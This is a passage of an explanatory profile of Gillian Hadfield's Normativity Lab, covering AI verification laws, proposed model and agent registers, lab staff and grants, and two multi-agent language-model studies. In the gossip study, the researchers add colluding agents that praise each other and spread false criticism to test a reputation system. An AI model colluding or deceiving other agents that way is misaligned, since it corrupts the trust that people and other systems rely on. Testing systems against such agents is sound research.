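The version that reached legislatures is the Independent Verification Organization (IVO) model, in which state-approved private bodies assess whether AI systems meet safety standards. Its main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations. Hadfield is not a neutral observer of Fathom's work, as she has been a senior advisor to it since 2025, according to her curriculum vitae (Hadfield, 2026). Her faculty page at the policy school also discloses the role. Fathom sponsored California's IVO bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

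On her website, Hadfield calls the IVO model "a concrete instantiation" of regulatory markets and writes that her research helped shape it. The influence is plausible, but the description is generous, because a regulatory market requires firms to buy oversight and the IVO model lets them go without it. Firms that opt in get some protection from liability, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) explains.

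### What the bills contain

California has gone furthest. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the IVO bill, on September 9, 2026. An earlier version, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), was closer to Hadfield's proposal. The state's attorney general would have approved private regulators for renewable three-year terms. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified system, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), compares with a regulatory market as follows:

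| Regulatory market | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Government sets outcomes for AI systems | No. The criteria concern the IVO's expertise, methods and independence |
| Government licenses private regulators | Yes, as designated IVOs, with criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| AI firms must buy oversight | No. No developer has to hire an IVO |
| Regulators compete | Possibly. The law sets no limit on the number of IVOs |
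| Government audits results and can revoke licenses | Partly. IVOs report annually and can lose their designation, but the state need not measure their clients' results |

The law lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives companies a much weaker reason to hire an IVO than the presumption in the earlier bill did.

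Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that they would create a separate Californian regime before national and international standards had settled. Illinois makes audits compulsory, which SB 813 does not. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the state's July 2026 law requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

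Other states have done less. Virginia passed an IVO law in April 2026, but it only orders a feasibility study, due on November 1, according to a summary by the legislative tracker PRIA. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a full licensing scheme under the same bill number, probably the bill as introduced. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot program in May 2026, according to Fathom. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would license IVOs. The Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* lists the Ohio bill as introduced, with no committee action.

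U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Fathom (2026) describes it as a plan for a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers for frontier models. Hadfield claims in her biography that elements of the *Jurimetrics* article are now in the proposed Great American AI Act, but she doesn't specify which ones.

### "Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance"

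In her 2026 paper on legal infrastructure, forthcoming in *PNAS*, Hadfield proposes regulatory markets, a register for frontier models, and a register for AI agents. She argues that the debate over AI law has focused on which rules to impose and neglected the institutions that produce and apply them.

Hadfield first proposed the model register in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would tell the government each model's size, how much computing power and data they used to train it, where the data came from, what safety tests they ran and what they know about the model's risks. The information would stay confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. Foreign developers would therefore have to register to reach the market.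 The government could halt a dangerous model's deployment by suspending its registration.

Hadfield presents registration as a step that governments can take before they settle the arguments about AI risk. This is true of disclosure, but an official who uses the power to suspend has to decide how much risk is too much. Enforcement would be harder for models that businesses download and run internally, and Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check registration should cover them.

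The agent register is meant to solve a simpler problem, finding out whom to sue over an AI agent's actions. If an agent orders goods and doesn't pay, the supplier may not know who sent it. Companies already register a legal address and someone to receive court papers, and Hadfield wants each agent to have a similar public record that leads to a responsible person or business. She thinks there is a reasonable chance that agents will eventually need legal personhood, the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. The register would be useful even if that never happens, because a supplier has to know whom to sue under almost any liability rule.

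### Policy staff and the 2026 fellowship

In June 2025, Johns Hopkins advertised for a policy researcher to turn this kind of research into briefs and white papers, advocate for it among officials and companies, and act as liaison between Hadfield's lab and outside collaborators. The university asked for five years' experience, aimed to pay about $90,000, and would let the researcher work from Baltimore or Washington. The advertisement lists the department as "Hadfield Lab" but the personnel area as the School of Government and Policy, so the post belonged administratively to the policy school, even though much of the work was for the lab.

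The 2026 AGI Governance Fellowship also looks like a policy school program. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. Hadfield ran the fellowship at the university's Washington center with two co-directors from outside the Normativity Lab, Seth Lazar of the MINT lab and Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The three had already collaborated on *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on how legal rules and reasoning methods could guide the design of AI systems. Another initiative, "Governing the AI Transition", is at the planning stage.

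## Members, funding and first research at Johns Hopkins

### The first traces of the lab

Neither Hadfield nor Johns Hopkins appears to have announced a founding date for the Normativity Lab. The earliest known use of the name is in a Johns Hopkins job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Fellow*, which was online by December 1, 2024, five months after Hadfield arrived. The job was a one-year post in Baltimore for someone who could combine social science with computer modeling. Its duties included mentoring students, helping with grant applications and possibly coordinating the lab's activities, so the lab was probably still very small.

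That same month, Hadfield and colleagues gave a tutorial on alignment in humans and machines at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The tutorial's website included a Johns Hopkins call for a postdoc and PhD students that named Hadfield but not the lab. Students who applied through the call would normally have started in fall 2025.

The lab's name seems to date from Hadfield's move to Johns Hopkins, but the research program is older. While she was still in Toronto, the Schwartz Reisman Institute advertised a postdoctoral fellowship in a program she headed on human normativity and group coordination. The institute's *SRI's annual conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, returns in May of 2024* summarizes that call without using the lab's name.

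Hadfield wanted postdocs starting in 2026 to have more technical experience. According to the notice on the job board of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, the ideal candidate had run experiments with multi-agent systems and, preferably, had trained models to interpret norms. The posts now lasted 12 to 18 months, and postdocs could work in Baltimore or Washington.

### Members in 2026

The lab grew slightly during 2026. A copy of Normativity Lab's *Lab Members* page saved in January lists Hadfield, three postdocs, seven doctoral students, an undergraduate and three staff. By October the lab had added a research scientist, Konstantinos Mitsopoulos, a doctoral student, Iliana Maifeld-Carucci, and an undergraduate intern, Navya Mehrotra. Muhamed Sulejmanagic, the lab's AI policy researcher, was no longer on the page. Hadfield's February 2026 curriculum vitae already lists Maifeld-Carucci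 among her current students, along with Marion Annau, a law doctoral student who is on neither version of the page.

The researchers on the October page of the Normativity Lab, leaving out undergraduates, were:

| Researcher | Role | Field | Link to Toronto or the Vector Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebekah Gelpí | Postdoc | Psychology of norms and culture | Toronto PhD; affiliated with the Schwartz Reisman Institute and Vector |
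| Harsh Satija | Postdoc | Reinforcement learning, oversight of AI | Postdoc at Vector |
| Maria Ryskina | Postdoc | Language processing, norms of argument | Fellowship at Vector |
| Konstantinos Mitsopoulos | Associate research scientist | Computational cognitive science | None listed |
| Alexander Bernier | Visiting doctoral student | Law | Toronto law doctorate in progress |
| Shuhui Zhu | PhD candidate, University of Waterloo | Cooperation among AI agents | Vector |
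| Andrea Wynn | PhD student, collaborator | AI safety, human–AI collaboration | None listed |
| Binze Li | PhD student | Unwritten rules in shared environments | None listed |
| Kuleen Sasse | PhD student | AI and institutions | None listed |
| Austen Liao | PhD student | AI alignment | None listed |
| Iliana Maifeld-Carucci | PhD student | Computational social science | None listed |
| Matthew Renze | Doctor of Engineering student | AI agents that track their own uncertainty | None listed |

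All three postdocs have a link to Toronto, and two hold their fellowships at the Vector Institute, but most of the doctoral students have no such link. So Hadfield relied on her Canadian network for experienced researchers and recruited students through Johns Hopkins. The group is looser than the name "Johns Hopkins lab" suggests, because some members' main institution is in Canada.

The lab's pages don't include joining dates, so its first members are hard to identify. Zhu has the earliest dated tie to the research, having co-written *Altared Environments* in 2024, but it is unclear whether she belonged to the lab then. Wynn and Satija had a study with Hadfield at a machine learning workshop in July 2025, and its code is in an online account under the lab's name, so only these two can safely be called early members. Li, Liao and Sasse may have joined through the December 2024 call, since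 all three were on the lab's page by January 2026.

Hadfield's former postdocs from the Toronto years include Atrisha Sarkar, Graham Noblit and Hayane Dahmen. In 2026 Hadfield and Sarkar published an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* on how recommender systems and organizations that promote particular viewpoints distort what people say in public. They are working with two others on a paper about promises, partnerships and classification institutions.

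### Grants

Hadfield brought her largest research grant with her. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists her as a 2023 senior fellow of AI2050, so she won the fellowship before the move. The $999,900 grant covered 2023 to 2025, including her first year and a half at Johns Hopkins. According to Schmidt Sciences, the project aimed to work out how to build normatively competent AI and to make sure that developers build it that way.

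Five grants with stated amounts on her February 2026 curriculum vitae ran beyond 2024:

| Grant | Amount | Years | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 senior fellowship | $999,900 | 2023–2025 | In Toronto |
| Canadian social science research council, on the democratic accountability of AI | $114,734 | 2024–2026 | Probably in Toronto |
| AI2050 compute fund, for "normative infrastructure" | $156,250 | 2025–2026 | After the move |
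| AI2050 collaboration fund | $26,000 | 2025 | After the move |
| Johns Hopkins Discovery Award | $150,000 | 2025–2027 | After the move |

The three later grants total $332,250, a third of the fellowship amount, and more than half of that came from the program that had already made Hadfield a fellow. She shares the Discovery Award with at least one other investigator. The total excludes any research money from the Bloomberg chair, for which she gives no amount.

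Hadfield may also have lost some Canadian funding because of the move. Her February curriculum vitae dates her Canada CIFAR AI Chair to 2022–2027 in one place and 2022–2025 in another, possibly because she gave up the last two years. Even so, both studies described below acknowledge computing resources from Ontario, the Canadian government and the Vector Institute's corporate sponsors, and neither acknowledges a grant from Johns Hopkins. By June 2026 Hadfield also had a part-time research post at Google, according to her curriculum vitae of that month.

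### "Talk Isn't Always Cheap"

In a multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question separately, read each other's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. Earlier studies had mostly used copies of one model, or models of similar ability, and found that debate improved accuracy. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested whether debate also helps when some of the models are much weaker than others.

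The researchers used GPT-4o-mini (the strongest model), Llama-3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B (the weakest). They formed ten different groups of three, some with three copies of one model and some mixed. Each group answered 100 randomly chosen questions from each of three tests: CommonSenseQA, on everyday knowledge; MMLU, on 57 academic and professional subjects; and GSM8K, on school math problems. The researchers repeated this five times. They compared a majority vote after two rounds of debate with a majority vote on the models' initial answers, which separates the effect of debate from the benefit of having three models instead of one.

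Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. Six of the ten groups improved on math, and a group with one of each model gained 5.6 percentage points on MMLU.

Wynn and colleagues emphasize that debate can do harm even when the stronger models are in the majority. They have good evidence of this for groups of two Llamas and one Mistral, whose accuracy fell by about 7 or 8 points on every test. The evidence is weak for groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, because their accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points in either direction, which could easily be chance with five runs of 100 questions.

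The way models changed their answers helps explain the losses. Most models that started with a wrong answer never corrected it, and among all the models that switched, more went from right to wrong than the reverse. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the others agreed with it. Disagreement from two other models is a real reason to doubt an answer, so this alone doesn't prove blind conformity. But the models became less accurate overall, which shows that they gave the disagreement too much weight.

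Wynn and colleagues then tried to get the models to put more weight on accuracy. Political scientists have found that people give less partisan answers to factual questions if they earn money for correct ones. The researchers copied this by telling each model that it would get a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize the total. These instructions didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches, and in many cases there were more of them. The models were only told about the payoff and weren't trained with it, so the result is weak evidence about whether real rewards for accuracy would work.

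The standard debate instruction may have caused part of the problem, because telling the models to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" encourages deference. The models were also small and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The study doesn't test the kind of debate that AI safety researchers first proposed, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge who decides between them and aren't supposed to give way to each other.

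Still, it is useful evidence for a lab that wants AI agents to learn local norms by watching others, because such agents have to know when the others are wrong. Wynn and Satija returned to this problem in *Reading the Room*, their 2026 study of copied habits. Ryskina is working on a possible remedy, training language models to follow norms of argument so that non-experts can trust the models' conclusions.

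### "Talk, Judge, Cooperate"

Hadfield's theory of norms depends on ordinary members of a group punishing violations, and gossip is one of the easiest ways to do it. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip can make selfish language-model agents help each other. Zhu led the work from Waterloo and the Vector Institute, and Hadfield is the only author from Johns Hopkins. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

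The main experiment is a donation game with nine agents. In each round, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another agent gets 5. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the favor. Donating makes sense for a selfish agent only if other agents will hear about it and help in turn, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity.

Whether that can work depends on how the game ends and who knows what. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to donate in it. Then nobody has a reason to donate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. If the game goes on forever but donations stay private, refusing is again the best choice. Cooperation becomes possible when the game has no end and everyone learns what each donor did. Suppose that agents refuse to help anyone who has ever refused. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, so with a cost c, a benefit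 b and a discount factor γ for later rounds, an agent that keeps donating can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses gets nothing from then on. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Zhu and colleagues mostly set γ to 0.99. But universal refusal is also an equilibrium, so the theory can't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

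In the gossip version, each recipient had to choose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and write a short public message about the donor. The researchers told every agent to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They ran the game five times with each of eight models. All games stopped after 36 rounds, so an "endless" game was one that the agents believed would continue. The share of rounds in which donors gave was:

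| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model, usually by a large amount. Results for Gemini, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 varied widely between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 points.

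Zhu and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, the last four in the table, respond more to incentives, while ordinary chat models often cooperate when it isn't in their interest. The donation game supports this only in part. Most of the cooperation against self-interest came from two chat models, GPT-4o Mini and Llama 4. The best comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which was tested with reasoning both off and on and behaved almost identically. A second game, in which both agents choose at once, fits the conclusion better. When agents could gossip and the game had no known end, DeepSeek with reasoning on cooperated 100% of the time, compared with 23% for Gemini and 17% for Llama 4.

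The researchers also tested the system against an agent that always refused to donate and never gossiped. The other agents helped it less and less as they met it. The researchers then added two colluding agents that praised each other, spread false criticism and never donated. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders. Gossip also raised total welfare in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers could pass off low-quality goods.

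A weakness of the experiment is that its instructions hint that reputation matters, so agents don't have to discover this themselves. The rules in the gossip version include the line "Future agents may condition their behavior on past messages," and the instructions for recipients suggest using the message log to judge whether a donor is trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless write that their prompts do not prescribe cooperation or the tracking of reputations. Gossip was also compulsory and carried no penalty, whereas real witnesses may keep quiet to avoid trouble.

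The proof that gossip can sustain cooperation also has a gap. In its strategy, agents refuse to help anyone whom a recipient has ever reported for refusing, and recipients truthfully report every refusal. An agent that refuses to help a known offender is therefore reported too, and loses all future help. It would do better to donate to the offender, so the threat of punishment isn't credible. The agents need a further rule that refusing an offender is acceptable. Punishment works only if everyone can tell it apart from an offense, which is what Hadfield means by classification.

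It may also be part of why words worked better than scores, since a written message, unlike a single digit, can explain why a donor refused. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents what the numbers meant, and even then several models did worse.

### Benchmarks in progress

The lab is also building tests of whether AI can follow norms. Sasse and Hadfield are working with Tiziano Piccardi on a benchmark for how language models handle norms that change over time or differ between groups. They are preparing another on legal reasoning with Ziang Xiao. Li, Hadfield and Tianmin Shu are designing a third for embodied agents, such as robots, that have to adapt to the norms of those around them. Hadfield's June 2026 curriculum vitae listed all three as works in progress.

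The benchmark on changing norms would measure whether a model detects a change in a community's norms. The two newer studies don't measure this, and the berry experiments rewarded agents for learning one fixed rule. Mitsopoulos has joined Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on a continuation of the altar research, which was also unfinished in June.
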